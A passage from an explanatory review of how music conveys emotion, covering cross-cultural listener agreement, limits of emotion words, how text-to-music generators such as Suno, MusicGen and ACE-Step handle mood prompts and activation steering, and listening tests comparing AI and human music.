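| Arousal | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Nine separate feelings | 0.39 | 0.62 |

Ratings from different countries agreed closely on how stirring the popular songs were, somewhat less on how pleasant a feeling they produced, and much less on the nine separate feelings. Much of the drop for the separate feelings may be noise, but it could also mean that music doesn't convey fine shades of feeling to everyone alike.

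The amount of data per country shows why. People who rated popular songs gave about 20 ratings each. The median country in the comparison had 681 participants, so it supplied only about 50 ratings per song, spread over nine feelings. A typical country's average for tenderness in one song therefore rests on five or six ratings. Averages that shaky cannot correlate strongly, even if the two populations respond identically. The standard formula is:

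*r*(observed) = *r*(true) × √(*R*₁ × *R*₂)

*R*₁ and *R*₂ are the reliabilities of the two countries' averages, meaning the share of the variation in each that is not noise. If the true correlation were 0.8 and half the variation in each country's averages were noise, the observed correlation would be 0.4.

Yurdum and colleagues think 0.39 is probably a lower bound, and correcting for noise raised it. The unfamiliar songs each received about eight times as many ratings as the popular ones, and correcting for noise raised the figure for the unfamiliar songs from 0.62 to 0.77. The valence and arousal figures may be too high. Combining 25 words into two dimensions averages out much of the noise, and imputation fills gaps with patterns from the whole data set, which could make countries look more alike than they are.

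Some of the disagreement is probably real. The correlations behind the 0.39 ranged from 0.15 to 0.52, so even the highest was modest. People who learned English as a second language may understand "dreamy" or "tender" a little differently. A hit song may also bring back memories for listeners in one country but not another, which could be why popular music produced less agreement than music almost nobody had heard. As a further reason, Yurdum and colleagues suggest that lullabies and dance songs may work in their settings because they reliably evoke certain reactions.

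Cowen and colleagues, by contrast, found better agreement on specific feelings than on valence and arousal, but the two studies aren't directly comparable. Cowen's listeners rated valence and arousal directly, whereas Yurdum and colleagues calculated them from many GEMS words, which made the scores unusually stable. The studies also offered listeners different words and used different music. Neither study settles whether listeners from different cultures agree more on specific feelings or on broad dimensions.

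Both studies measure culture crudely. Tang (2024), in *The important role of self in cross-cultural investigations of affective experiences*, argues that music researchers have defined culture too narrowly and should look for it in the individual, the music and the setting. All the players in the 2026 study could read English, their median age was in the early twenties, and the larger national samples were disproportionately Western. Yurdum and colleagues took some reassurance from an older data set, in which speakers of other languages, including people in three relatively isolated small-scale societies, had judged what the same songs were for. The players' ratings predicted those judgments. The players' native languages mattered about as little as their countries did.

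### How far individuals agree

Yurdum and colleagues found that ratings of popular music varied much more between individuals in the same country than between countries: 12 times as much for valence and 10 times as much for arousal. Differences between songs were 4 times as large as those between countries for valence and 77 times as large for arousal. The listener therefore mattered about three times as much as the song for valence, while the song mattered nearly eight times as much as the listener for arousal. A musician can probably control how stirring a piece is more easily than how pleasant it feels.

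The statistical model behind these ratios gave each listener a single overall level, so the listener's share reflects how high each person's scores are across all songs. Some people may simply use the top of the scale more. The model did not measure how much one person's response to a particular song differs from other people's, information that a system for fitting music to individuals would need.

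The *EMMA* ratings give a better idea of it. The median agreement score for an excerpt was 0.85 across the nine GEMS feelings, which researchers conventionally call good. But that is the reliability of an average taken over about 29 listeners. The Spearman–Brown formula connects it to the agreement between single listeners:

*R* = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

If the average rating from 29 listeners (*k*) has a reliability (*R*) of 0.85, the typical correlation between two listeners (*r*) is only about 0.16. An average profile can therefore be reliable even when pairs of listeners hardly agree.

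This limits how well any music can score, whoever or whatever makes it. If a composer's intended profile of nine feelings exactly matched the listeners' true average, it would still correlate at only about 0.4, the square root of 0.16, with the ratings of one typical listener. It would correlate at about 0.92 with the average ratings of 29 listeners. So if one person doesn't feel what a prompt asked for, the generator may still have done as well as a human composer could. Researchers need to know how human-made music scores with the same listeners and the same rating form before they can attribute a low score to the generator.

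The 0.4 is only a rough guide. It concerns felt emotion, and people may agree more about the emotion a piece expresses. The excerpts were existing recordings that weren't made to convey one specific feeling. Some of the disagreement may also be inconsistency, as one person might choose different words for the same piece on another day. Agreement also varied a lot between excerpts, and was higher for joyful or energetic music and for music people liked. Even with 35 listeners, nearly a quarter of the excerpts would have had a reliability below 0.80.

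How much someone liked the excerpt was the strongest predictor of how intense their feelings were, followed by their current mood and how well they knew the music. Fixed traits like age, gender and personality had only small effects.

### Feelings without names

Listeners may agree more about what they feel than these numbers indicate, because they may understand the rating words differently. Felix Mendelssohn took a similar view in a letter of October 1842 to Marc-André Souchay, who had asked what some of his *Songs Without Words* meant. Mendelssohn wrote that he found music clearer than words, contrary to the common complaint, and that the thoughts it expressed to him were too definite for words. He added that a word such as "melancholy" means different things to different people, and that only the music can arouse the same feeling in each of them.

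Mendelssohn makes two claims in his letter, and they need different evidence. The first is that musical feeling is finer than language, which is plausible because many distinct pieces would get the same GEMS profile. The second is that different listeners have the same precise feeling even though they describe it differently. Low agreement on GEMS words neither refutes nor supports this second claim, since Mendelssohn expected people to disagree about words, but people who describe a piece differently may also feel different things.

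The philosopher Diana Raffman offers an explanation for part of this in *Language, Music, and Mind* (1993). Listeners can hear that one note is slightly sharper than another, or that a player has slightly delayed a beat. But they remember music in categories, such as the notes of a scale, that are much coarser than the differences they can hear. So they notice a nuance as it goes by but cannot name it or reliably recognise it later.

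Raffman's argument is about nuances of sound. It extends to emotion only if small differences in sound produce small differences in feeling. They probably do in some cases, since performers can change the character of a phrase with timing alone, but a listener might also hear that a note is slightly sharp and feel no different.

A difference that people cannot name can still affect their choices, so the claim that a piece of AI music has or lacks a quality no questionnaire can capture may still be testable. Researchers could play two versions of a phrase and ask which one feels more like a third. A listener who cannot tell the feelings apart will be right half the time, so consistent success would show that she can detect some difference, even if she cannot name it. That difference might be one of tempo or loudness, though, so researchers would have to match the versions closely or have her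 compare the music with something other than music.

Listeners can describe the emotion in music without words, for example by choosing colours. *Color, Music, and Emotion* describes earlier research in which people in the United States and Mexico chose virtually identical colours to go with orchestral music, though Mexicans have plenty of exposure to Western music. Listeners can also indicate where in the body they feel a piece. Putkinen and colleagues (2024), in *Bodily maps of musical sensations across cultures*, found that the maps of Western and East Asian listeners correlated at between 0.80 and 0.91. Avoiding words did not produce a finer description in that study, however, as sad, tender and scary songs all gave similar maps, centred on the chest and head.

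## How emotion is put into a generator and where detail is lost

A text-to-music model learns what feelings sound like mostly from recordings paired with written descriptions, so people's trouble naming the feelings in music also limits the model. Suppose a woman who has resigned from her job types "slow solo piano, relief with some regret left in it". A text encoder turns her prompt into numbers, a generator uses them to produce a compressed version of the music, and a decoder turns that into sound. The regret can disappear at any of these stages, or earlier, during training.

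### From a sentence to a recording

*TADA! Tuning Audio Diffusion Models through Activation Steering* (Staniszewski, Zaleska and colleagues, 2026) reproduces several captions from MusicCaps, a public set of music clips with written descriptions. Most of the words in these captions describe instruments and singing, and mood gets a short phrase such as "The atmosphere is sentimental."

If captions use "sad" for grief, loneliness and regret, a model learns to associate the word with all three. Suppose one in twenty clips captioned "sad" conveys something like tender regret. A model that learned the captions perfectly would then produce tender regret for about one in twenty "sad" prompts. Asking for "regret" helps only if enough captions contain that word or a similar one. Without such captions, the model may be able to produce the right music, but the user has no reliable way to request it.

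The text encoder is usually a language model, such as T5, already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. It gives similar numbers to words that people use in similar ways. This helps with rare words, because a generator that has seen few captions containing "wistful" can use what it learned from captions containing "nostalgic". But it can also lose the difference between near-synonyms. If "regret" and "sadness" have similar numbers, the generator may treat them alike unless it learned to distinguish them in training.

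In *Story2MIDI*, Shokri, Salem and colleagues (2025) built a system that writes piano music to suit a short text. When they plotted the language model RoBERTa's representations of texts from the four quadrants of the valence–arousal plane, the four groups overlapped heavily. A two-dimensional plot can hide differences that exist in the full representations, so the overlap doesn't prove that RoBERTa had lost them.

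Their solution separated the quadrants better but removed finer distinctions. They took Reddit comments that people had labelled using 27 emotions and assigned each emotion to a quadrant. They then trained the encoder to give similar numbers to comments from the same quadrant and different numbers to comments from different ones. As a result, the encoder learned not to distinguish sadness from disappointment. Relief and disappointment went into different quadrants, so no single quadrant fits a text that expresses both.

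Generators work in two main ways. MusicGen, an open model from Meta, predicts **tokens**, which are entries in fixed tables of sound patterns. The first table gives a rough version of each instant of sound, and further tables correct the remaining error. MusicGen picks each token at random, weighted by how probable it is given the prompt and the music so far. **Diffusion** models such as Stable Audio Open start with random noise in a compressed form and remove a little of it at each step, working on the whole clip at once. In both designs, cross-attention layers apply the encoded prompt to each moment of the music.

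Both kinds of generator commonly use guidance. At each step the model makes one prediction with the prompt (*c*) and one without it (*u*), and exaggerates the difference:

guided prediction = *u* + *w* × (*c* − *u*)

When *w* is 1, this is just the prediction with the prompt. Developers usually set it higher, which makes the music follow the prompt more closely but vary less. Suppose mournful and bittersweet piano pieces are equally common, and the word "sad" appears in the captions of 90% of the mournful ones but only 45% of the bittersweet ones. Without guidance, "sad piano" would produce a bittersweet piece one time in three. In an idealised account, setting *w* to 3 cubes the 2-to-1 ratio of mournful to bittersweet pieces, making it 8 to 1, so only one result in nine would be bittersweet.

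Guidance would help the woman if the model had learned what relief mixed with regret sounds like, because it would favour the clearest examples. It does harm when the model has learned only the broader word. Models also differ in how varied their music is. *LARA-Gen* (Mei, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured the average distance in sound between clips that a model generated from prompts containing an emotion word. The distance was 1.9 for ACE-Step, an open diffusion-type model, and 3.5 for another model, InspireMusic, compared with 3.0 for the reference recordings.

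Her sentence also implies an order, because regret that is "left" remains after something else has passed. But the model uses the same encoded sentence to generate every moment of the piece. It can learn some order from captions that describe a build-up or a quiet ending, but not from captions that give one mood for a whole clip. She could easily get a piece that is mildly sad throughout.

The decoder probably loses the least detail. Compression discards some acoustic detail, which might blur a faint breath or the attack of a note, but the generator has already set the melody, harmony and pace by this stage.

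### Numbers, recordings and timed instructions

Instead of emotion words, Mei and colleagues gave MusicGen a valence score and an arousal score, each from 1 to 9. They argue that words can't reliably separate states such as "melancholic" and "sorrowful". A small network turns the two scores into a list of numbers the same length as an encoded word and places it in front of the text. The generator can then use the scores much as it uses a word in the prompt.

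They trained this system on about 5,000 synthetic pieces labelled with valence and arousal, and rewarded it for developing internal representations that matched those of MERT, a model that analyses music. To compare numbers with words, they trained another copy of MusicGen on the same pieces, but replaced each pair of scores with the closest emotion word. A music emotion recognition model then estimated the valence and arousal of new clips. The table shows how well these estimates agreed with the targets, where 1 is perfect agreement.

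| Version of MusicGen | Arousal | Valence |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion words, no extra training | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Emotion words, extra training | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Numbers, extra training | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Numbers, extra training and matching to MERT | 0.87 | 0.81 |

Most of the improvement came from the extra training, and using numbers added much less. Words did badly at first largely because the generator hadn't learned how this collection used them. The recognition model was also trained on the same collection, which favours the versions of the generator trained on it.

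Ten students rated 48 clips, some of them reference recordings. Their arousal ratings correlated with the targets at 0.88 for the full system with numbers and 0.71 for the trained version with words. For valence, the correlations were 0.65 and 0.61, a difference that could easily be due to chance with so few clips.

Even exact scores may not identify the feeling a user wants, since different feelings can share the same valence and arousal. The experiment used one fixed sentence as the text prompt, so it did not test whether the scores still work when a user also describes the music in detail.

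Reference audio can convey qualities that nobody has named. The woman could upload a recording that has the right mixture of feelings and ask for something similar. But the generator has to infer which qualities she wants copied, and it may copy the piano sound and miss the regret. *How Well Do Generative Music Models Follow Emotion Conditioning?* (2026) compared open models and found that text conveyed emotion better than audio did.

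Some systems accept two recordings. Udio blends two reference songs with a slider, and its help page recommends staying near an even split. Someone could try a relieved song and a regretful one, but blending their styles won't necessarily combine the two feelings. If one song is bright and quick and the other dark and slow, the result might be moderately bright, moderately quick and emotionally neutral.

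Time-varying controls address the problem of order by letting a user give different instructions for different sections, or draw a curve of valence and arousal for the generator to follow. In the woman's piece, the first minute could become steadily calmer, and a heavier left-hand part could return in the last twenty seconds. This helps only if she knows which musical changes would convey the feeling, or if the generator can translate "regret returns" into them.

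### Steering the model from inside

Changing one word in a prompt usually produces a completely different piece, so a user who wants the same piece slightly sadder can't get it by rewording the prompt. Activation steering is an attempt to solve this by changing the model's internal numbers, called activations, during generation.

Staniszewski and colleagues, whose study first appeared in February 2026, used pairs of contrasting prompts. For mood, each pair added "happy song" and "sad song" to the same description, such as "a jazz piece". They averaged the activations from each run over time, subtracted the sad average from the happy one, and averaged the differences over all *N* pairs:

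*v* = (1/*N*) × Σ (*h*ᵢ⁺ − *h*ᵢ⁻)

The result, *v*, is a direction from sad to happy. They then scaled this direction by a strength, *α*, and added it to the activations, *h*, of a new piece:

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*

Suppose a layer has only three activations, which average (2, 5, 1) for happy prompts and (4, 1, 1) for sad ones. Subtracting the sad averages from the happy ones gives the direction (−2, 4, 0). If a new piece has activations of (3, 2, 6), steering it with a strength of 0.25 adds a quarter of that direction and changes them to (2.5, 3, 6). A negative strength would make the piece sadder. Real layers have far more activations, and the team calculated a separate direction for each step of the diffusion process.

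They also looked for the best layers to steer. They generated a piece from one prompt, such as "trumpet", but gave a single layer the information from a contrasting prompt, such as "violin". If the music then matched the violin prompt more closely, that layer helped control the instrument. Two neighbouring layers of ACE-Step's 24 had most of the control, averaged over instruments, genres, vocals, tempo and mood. Control was also concentrated in a few layers in two other open models, Stable Audio Open and AudioLDM2.

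The main test used the first version of ACE-Step and nine concepts, with 100 thirty-second tracks for each steering strength. Stronger steering adds more of the concept but also changes more of the original piece, so the score was the area under a curve plotting similarity to the concept against how much of the original survived. Two programs that compare audio with text measured similarity. With one, steering only the two key layers scored 0.104 on average, steering every layer scored 0.075, and changing the prompt partway through generation scored 0.084. A more complex steering method, which first separates the activations into simpler features, scored 0.118.

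Steering the two key layers worked less well for mood, which scored 0.049, than for adding a piano, which scored 0.107. This may be because the programs recognise a piano more easily than cheerfulness. But steering all the other layers instead still scored 0.036 for mood, while the piano score fell to about zero. Mood in ACE-Step therefore seems much less confined to those two layers, perhaps because it depends on tempo, harmony and instruments together.

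Thirty-two listeners gave 1,279 ratings of steered clips. Steering the two key layers scored highest of the methods they heard, at 3.32 on a 1-to-5 scale for how seamlessly the change was made. But these clips varied only piano, female vocals and tempo. For mood, the team compared the programs' similarity scores with the brightness of the sound, and the two correlated at up to 0.998 as steering increased. The team takes this as support for the programs, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The correlation compares averages at each steering strength, and any two quantities that rise steadily with strength will correlate strongly. Steering could have made the tracks sound brighter without making them feel much happier.

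This version of steering also can't represent mixed feelings. The sad direction is the happy direction with its sign reversed, so adding equal amounts of both leaves the piece unchanged. Relief and regret would need separate directions. Researchers could look for a regret direction by contrasting "regretful song" with "sad song", but only if the model already responded differently to the two prompts. Because the team averaged the activations over time, the direction also doesn't record which feeling comes first.

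### Timing, touch and voice

Two pianists can play the same notes and convey different feelings. One might delay the top note of a phrase, play it more quietly than expected and let it run into the next note. A singer can let her voice thin out or crack on a word. A user's control over such details depends on whether the system generates notes or audio.

Note-based systems usually work with MIDI, a format that records which notes to play, when to play them, how long to hold them and how hard to strike them. Striking force, called velocity, mostly affects loudness. In *Story2MIDI* (December 2025), Shokri and colleagues trained a generator on 10,855 classical piano works, then on just over a thousand pop piano clips that annotators had sorted into the four quadrants. They used it to generate 100 pieces for each quadrant from texts the system hadn't seen.

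The pieces for high-arousal texts had significantly shorter notes than those for low-arousal texts. Pieces for pleasant texts were more often in a major key, though the system also used major keys too often for angry and fearful texts. Velocity was slightly higher for high-arousal texts, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. In a preliminary test, four listeners chose music that matched a text's arousal 70% of the time and its valence 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected from guessing.

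Note length depends on composition as well as performance. The average was measured in seconds, so a faster tempo, a busier rhythm or more detached playing could all shorten it. The result shows that the system changed its music to suit the target emotion, but not that it learned to perform expressively.

Shokri and colleagues suggest that velocity varied too little because their software sorts MIDI's 128 velocity levels into a small number of groups, which removes subtle differences in loudness. Some of the variation also seems to have been lost when the system interpreted the text. When they gave the generator the name of a quadrant instead of a text, its pieces closely matched the training clips on every measure, including velocity.

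Audio models produce the composition and the performance together. MusicGen has no separate stages for writing a melody and performing it, and a model that generates songs can produce a hesitation in a singer's voice along with the tune. These models can learn details that MIDI records poorly or not at all, such as breath and vibrato, even when captions don't mention them. But if listeners can hear nuances that they can't name, as Raffman argues, users will struggle to request them. An audio model's performance may therefore be expressive in ways that users can't control.

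Notes are easier to correct. In a MIDI file, the woman could delay one note by a twentieth of a second without changing anything else. She would need to know which note to move, and she would need a good instrument sound or a pianist to turn the file into convincing music.

### What commercial systems offered in late 2026

Suno released its v6 models in September 2026. In *Introducing v6*, Suno's chief executive, Shulman (2026), describes them as more expressive and better at understanding mood and the overall feel of a song, but gives no measurements. The new editing tools are easier to assess because they address specific problems. Users can change one section in plain language while keeping the rest, replace a single word of the lyrics, and combine text with audio, images and video. One of Suno's sample prompts asks for a song based on an image, a recording and a journal entry, so the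 woman could supply her own account of the resignation.

Suno users mostly control mood through descriptions and examples. Suno's *How to Use*, an older help page, describes sliders for how unusual the result should be and how closely it should follow the style description or an uploaded recording. Users can also list things to leave out. According to Suno's *v6 FAQ*, the Variety slider alters the user's style prompt to make the results more varied. This could work against a carefully worded request, so a user who wants to keep a phrase such as "some regret" can set the slider to zero.

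Suno's Studio editor includes tools for stretching clips and shaping fades. According to *Suno Guide*, an independent manual, users can also start from a MIDI file. These tools give users some control over the timing of a performance, but moving or stretching a clip is much cruder than changing how a pianist plays one note.

Google's Lyria 3.5 accepts text and images, and users set a song's length in the prompt, according to Google's *Generate music with Lyria 3.5*. Scenario's *Google Lyria* explains that users can also divide a song into timed sections, which suits a request for relief first and a return to regret at the end. Lyria 3.5's predecessor, Lyria 3 Pro, had no seed setting in the version Pika resells. A seed fixes the random numbers a generator starts from, so without one it is harder to repeat a result while changing a single instruction.

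The versions matter because a listening test from 2024 is weak evidence about a system released in 2026. In the table, the Suno versions up to V5 come from Suno's own timeline, the v5.5 date from Contrary Research, and the Lyria 3 Pro entry from Google's *Lyria 3 Pro* (2026).

| System | Date | Main changes or features |
|---|---|---|
| Suno V2 | Autumn 2023 | Songs up to 1 minute 20 seconds |
| Suno V3 | Spring 2024 | Songs up to 2 minutes |
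| Suno V3.5 | Summer 2024 | Up to 4 minutes, better song structure |
| Suno V4 | November 2024 | Better vocals |
| Suno V4.5 | May 2025 | Up to 8 minutes, follows prompts more closely |
| Suno V4.5+ | July 2025 | Adds vocals or instruments to a track |
| Suno V5 | September 2025 | Better sound, more natural vocals |
| Suno v5.5 | March 2026 | Users' own voices, personalised models |
| Lyria 3 Pro | March 2026 | Songs up to 3 minutes |
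| Suno v6 | September 2026 | Plain-language editing of sections |
| Lyria 3.5 | Available by October 2026 | Full songs, timed sections |

The descriptions of quality come from the companies themselves. Research on open models also goes out of date quickly. Mei et al. and Staniszewski et al. both tested the first version of ACE-Step, from 2025, but its developers released version 1.5 in February 2026.

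Suno has also retired every model before v6. It agreed to do so in its November 2025 settlement with Warner Music (Constantin, 2026, *Suno launches AI music models trained on licensed Warner and BMG catalogue*). Existing songs remain available, so researchers can play the recordings from an older test to new listeners. But they can't give V4 new prompts to check whether the original result holds.

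### Choosing among many results

A user can make up for an imprecise generator by rejecting what it gets wrong. She may not be able to describe the piece she wants, but she might recognise it when she hears it. If each result has a probability *p* of being right, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* results is right is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suno makes two songs for each request, so a user who makes ten requests gets twenty songs. If one song in twenty conveys the feeling she wants, she has a 64% chance of finding at least one. If only one in a thousand does, her chance is 2%, and she would need nearly 700 songs to have a 50% chance, which is about 35 hours of listening at three minutes each. Songs made from the same prompt also tend to resemble one another, so the search could take longer.

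Editing a piece can be much more efficient than regenerating all of it. Suppose a piece has four sections, and the generator gets each one right one time in five. A user would need to generate 625 complete pieces, on average, to get one with all four right. If she could keep the good sections and regenerate only the bad ones, she would need about 20 attempts at single sections. This assumes that changing one section leaves the others unchanged and that the sections still fit together. Reliable editing may therefore matter more to her than a generator that follows prompts slightly better.

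Some musicians treat the generated track as a draft. The singer-songwriter Ali Gatie told Axios that he uses Suno to turn rough ideas into demos, then finishes the songs with his producers. If a finished song is subtle and moving, Gatie and his producers deserve some of the credit, though the generator may deserve some too.

Human selection is a good answer to the claim that people can't make finely expressive music with these tools, but a weaker answer to the claim that generators can't convey a fine shade of feeling on request, because the person choosing supplies much of the precision. Researchers who test hand-picked tracks should therefore report how many they rejected. When they compare these tracks with human recordings, they should account for selection on both sides, since musicians often record several takes and keep the best.

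Selection also depends on one person's response to the music. Listeners often disagree about what a piece makes them feel, so a track that gives the woman the mixture of relief and regret she wanted may just make her friend sad.

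## Listening tests of whether the intended emotion comes across

The same track may convey relief and regret to one listener and only sadness to another. To test whether an intended emotion comes across, researchers can prompt a generator for a named emotion and ask people who haven't seen the prompt what emotion they hear in the music. If their answers match the prompt, the emotion has come across. These tests measure the emotion the music expresses, not whether listeners feel it.

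### Twelve words and six generators

Go, Han and colleagues (2025), in *AImoclips*, ran the broadest test of this kind. They chose 12 emotion words, three from each quarter of the valence–arousal plane:

- happy, excited, energetic (pleasant, high arousal)
- angry, anxious, scared (unpleasant, high arousal)
- sad, gloomy, dull (unpleasant, low arousal)
- relaxed, calm, tranquil (pleasant, low arousal)

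The researchers gave each emotion word to four open models (AudioLDM 2, MusicGen, Mustango and Stable Audio Open) and two commercial ones (Suno v4.5 and Udio v1.5 Allegro). Each prompt contained only the word and an instruction to leave out vocals, because lyrics could have conveyed the emotion by themselves. Every system made 14 clips for each word, and the researchers cut a random ten seconds from the middle of each clip. They then had 111 Korean speakers, most of them under 30, rate how pleasant and how aroused each clip sounded on scales from 1 to 9. The final data set has 991 clips.

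*AImoclips* then compared each clip's average ratings with published ratings of the English word in its prompt. "Happy", for example, scores 8.47 for valence and 6.05 for arousal. Among the examples on the project page, a "happy" clip from AudioLDM 2 scored 6.8 and 5.8. An "angry" clip from MusicGen scored 4.2 for valence, while the word scores 2.53. A few clips were far from their targets. Listeners found a "dull" clip from Stable Audio Open very pleasant, rating its valence at 7.17 against a target of 3.4.

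For all six systems, the clips tended to sound more neutral than the words. The average word lies about 3.1 points from the centre of the plane, and the average clip 1.9.

The commercial systems also made music that sounded too pleasant. Suno's and Udio's clips scored about 0.7 points higher for valence than the words, while clips from the four open models scored between 0.6 and 1.2 points lower. Suno's clips for "angry", "anxious" and "scared" averaged 5.5, slightly on the pleasant side of the midpoint. Go and colleagues suggest that people hear more pleasant emotions in music they like or in better-quality audio. The survey question may have added to this, because it asked how much pleasure the clip conveyed. Someone who enjoyed a well-produced angry guitar riff could reasonably have called it pleasant without hearing happiness in it.

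### How much the drift towards neutral means

Go and colleagues conclude that the generators have a limited ability to express subtle or polarised states. Their evidence about subtle states is weak because they didn't test any. They left out every word with a valence or arousal between 4 and 6, so that each remaining word would clearly belong to one quarter of the plane. Bittersweet feelings, which are partly pleasant and partly unpleasant, probably fall in the excluded range.

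The drift away from strong emotions could also come from the target scores. "Calm" has an arousal score of 1.67, so a clip could match it only if almost every listener chose 1 or 2. Even a ten-second clip of a human-composed lullaby might miss that score. Go and colleagues played no human-composed music, so their data can't show whether the drift comes from a weakness of the generators or from a difference between how people rate words and how they rate music.

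Each clip also had only four to nine ratings. If listeners' ratings of a clip typically vary by 1.5 points, the average of six ratings will typically be off by about 0.6. Any single clip's score is therefore unreliable, but this explains little of the overall drift towards the centre, because random errors mostly push averages away from the centre as often as towards it. Disagreement between listeners is a likelier cause. If half the listeners hear an ambiguous clip as peaceful and half as gloomy, its average valence will be neutral, as a bland clip's would be, even though none of them heard it as neutral.

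A Japanese study does include human-composed music. In *知覚感情の不整合* ("Mismatch in perceived emotion", 2025), Sakai, Fukuda and colleagues downloaded 120 instrumental tracks from the stock-music service Shutterstock, ten for each of 12 emotion words. They gave each track's written description to MusicGen to generate a second track. Then 206 people marked a point on the valence–arousal plane, where both scales run from −1 to +1, for the tracks and another for the music they would expect from each description. The expected point is a fairer target than the rating of a single word, because people set it with music in mind.

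| | Median valence | Median arousal | Variance of valence | Variance of arousal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music expected from the description | 0.38 | 0.29 | 0.232 | 0.341 |
| Human-composed track | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.233 | 0.336 |
| MusicGen track | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.221 | 0.308 |

Sakai and colleagues interpret MusicGen's lower medians as a shift towards neutral that the human tracks don't share. But because all the medians are positive, they would also fall if every MusicGen track, including the gloomy ones, sounded slightly less pleasant and less activated than it should. The variances help to distinguish these explanations, because the ratings would vary less if strong emotions of every kind were moving towards neutral. Valence ratings varied about as much for MusicGen as for the descriptions and the human tracks. Arousal ratings varied slightly less for MusicGen than for the descriptions,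 but not detectably less than for the human tracks. These figures fit a general shift towards unpleasant and calm better than a loss of emotional range, although disagreement between listeners could have hidden some narrowing.

The differences were also small, at most about a third of a standard deviation. MusicGen may have had an advantage, because its training data included music from Shutterstock and perhaps some of these tracks. Listeners saw on-screen instructions to report the emotion they felt, so some may have done that instead of reporting the emotion they heard in the music.

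### Sad and calm clips sound alike

In *AImoclips*, Go and colleagues found that listeners barely distinguished clips for pleasant words from clips for unpleasant ones when both were low in arousal. The valence scores of the words "relaxed", "calm" and "tranquil" are about 4.2 points higher, on average, than those of "sad", "gloomy" and "dull", but the scores of the corresponding clips differed by only 0.2 points.

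The table gives the difference for each system. A positive number means that the clips for pleasant words did sound more pleasant.

| System | High-arousal words | Low-arousal words |
|---|---|---|
| AudioLDM 2 | 2.1 | −0.3 |
| MusicGen | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Mustango | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Stable Audio Open | 1.2 | −0.1 |
| Suno v4.5 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Udio v1.5 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Three of the six systems made calm music that sounded no more pleasant than their sad music. Good sound quality didn't prevent this. Udio was one of the three, while MusicGen, an older open model, distinguished calm from sad music best.

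Tenderness, nostalgia, relief and gentle regret are mostly low in arousal, so users who want one of these emotions would need the most precision at low arousal. A generator that can't reliably make "calm" music sound more pleasant than "gloomy" music seems unlikely to distinguish gentle regret from plain sadness when given a one-word prompt.

Some of the overlap may have little to do with generators, since slow, quiet music suits both sadness and peace. In the cue experiment by Eerola and colleagues, major or minor mode mattered much less for peacefulness than for sadness. People also enjoy sad music, so they may rate a clip as pleasant even though they hear that it is mournful. A valence scale would then miss a distinction that listeners would make if asked to choose between "sad" and "peaceful". Pedrosa writes in *A Hierarchical Framework for Automatic Human-Centric Musical Affective Design*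 that traditional computer models that place music on the two axes also consistently fail to tell low-energy states apart.

### A smaller test with four answers

For *AI-Driven Music Generation and Emotion Conversion*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2024) had four students write prompts of up to 20 words around "energetic", "distressed", "sluggish" or "peaceful", with no other adjectives. One prompt described an energetic puppy running on a beach. Stable Audio, MusicGen and Google's MusicLM turned the prompts into 40-second clips, and 22 other students chose the matching emotion for each clip from the same four words. The conference paper reports 85 clips in the main test. According to He and Sun's summary, a 2025 journal version covers 75 clips and also found that "energetic" came across better than the low-arousal words.

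Averaged over the three systems, listeners recognised "energetic" 87% of the time, "distressed" 54%, "peaceful" 52% and "sluggish" 26%. Guessing would get 25%, so listeners did no better than chance, or barely better, on "sluggish". The figure for "distressed" is somewhat inflated because Stable Audio kept producing mostly noise when the prompt contained that word, and the team excluded those attempts.

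MusicGen can also start from existing music, so Gao and colleagues gave it clips from the first round and asked for new versions. Recognition of "energetic" fell from 76% for MusicGen's text-generated clips to 44% for the new versions, and "sluggish" fell to 15%, which is worse than guessing. Someone who uploads a recording to keep its mood could therefore be disappointed, at least with this early model. But each word had at most five text-generated clips per system, so one odd clip could change a percentage considerably.

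### Human and AI music on the emotion wheel

Unlike these two tests, *A study on the emotional accuracy of generative AI music* (Qi, Song and Yu, 2026) compared generators with human composers, using Robert Plutchik's wheel of emotions. The wheel arranges eight families of emotions in a circle, as four pairs of opposites. Each family has three grades of intensity, with the strongest at the centre. One family runs from serenity through joy to ecstasy. Emotions from different families can blend, as when joy and trust combine to form love.

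The study tested ecstasy, grief, rage and terror, each the strongest grade of its emotion family. For each emotion, the team chose four 30-second excerpts of human-composed music and four pieces from Suno V3. The listeners were 283 education students at a college in Sichuan, none with formal musical training, and they didn't know which pieces came from Suno. They chose from eight answers: the four target emotions plus admiration, amazement, loathing and vigilance. Someone guessing at random would be right 12.5% of the time.

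| Intended emotion | Human-composed | Suno V3 | Most common wrong answers for Suno V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rage | 78.4% | 53.0% | Terror 19.1%, loathing 13.4% |
| Ecstasy | 63.6% | 42.1% | Vigilance 23.3%, amazement 18.7% |
| Terror | 63.6% | 46.6% | Rage 19.4%, amazement 14.5% |
| Grief | 92.2% | 88.0% | Loathing 6.7% |

Students identified the intended emotion in Suno's pieces far more often than they would have by guessing. They did almost as well as with the human pieces for grief, but clearly worse for the other three emotions. Many of the mistakes were reasonable. Students also mistook human-composed terror for rage 19.8% of the time, which suggests that the two emotions are hard to tell apart in music from any source. The errors for ecstasy are more informative, because nearly a quarter of the answers for Suno's pieces were "vigilance". Those pieces may have conveyed energy and alertness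 without much joy.

Besides an emotion, each prompt specified a tempo range, a major or minor key and orchestral instruments. The prompt for grief specified a slow tempo and a minor key. Tempo and key explained most of the variation in sadness ratings in the experiment by Eerola and colleagues, so the prompts gave Suno much of what it needed. The prompts for rage and terror both specified a minor key, so the key couldn't help listeners tell them apart. The results therefore show how Suno responds to an emotion combined with musical instructions, and a user who typed only "grief" might get worse results.

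### A test of intensity

In a follow-up, Qi and colleagues asked students to choose between ecstasy, joy and serenity for the ecstasy pieces. Of these studies, this one comes closest to testing fine distinctions, because all three answers belong to the same family of emotions.

| Music | Heard as serenity | Heard as joy | Heard as ecstasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-composed | 1.4% | 40.3% | 58.3% |
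| Suno V3 | 25.8% | 29.0% | 45.2% |

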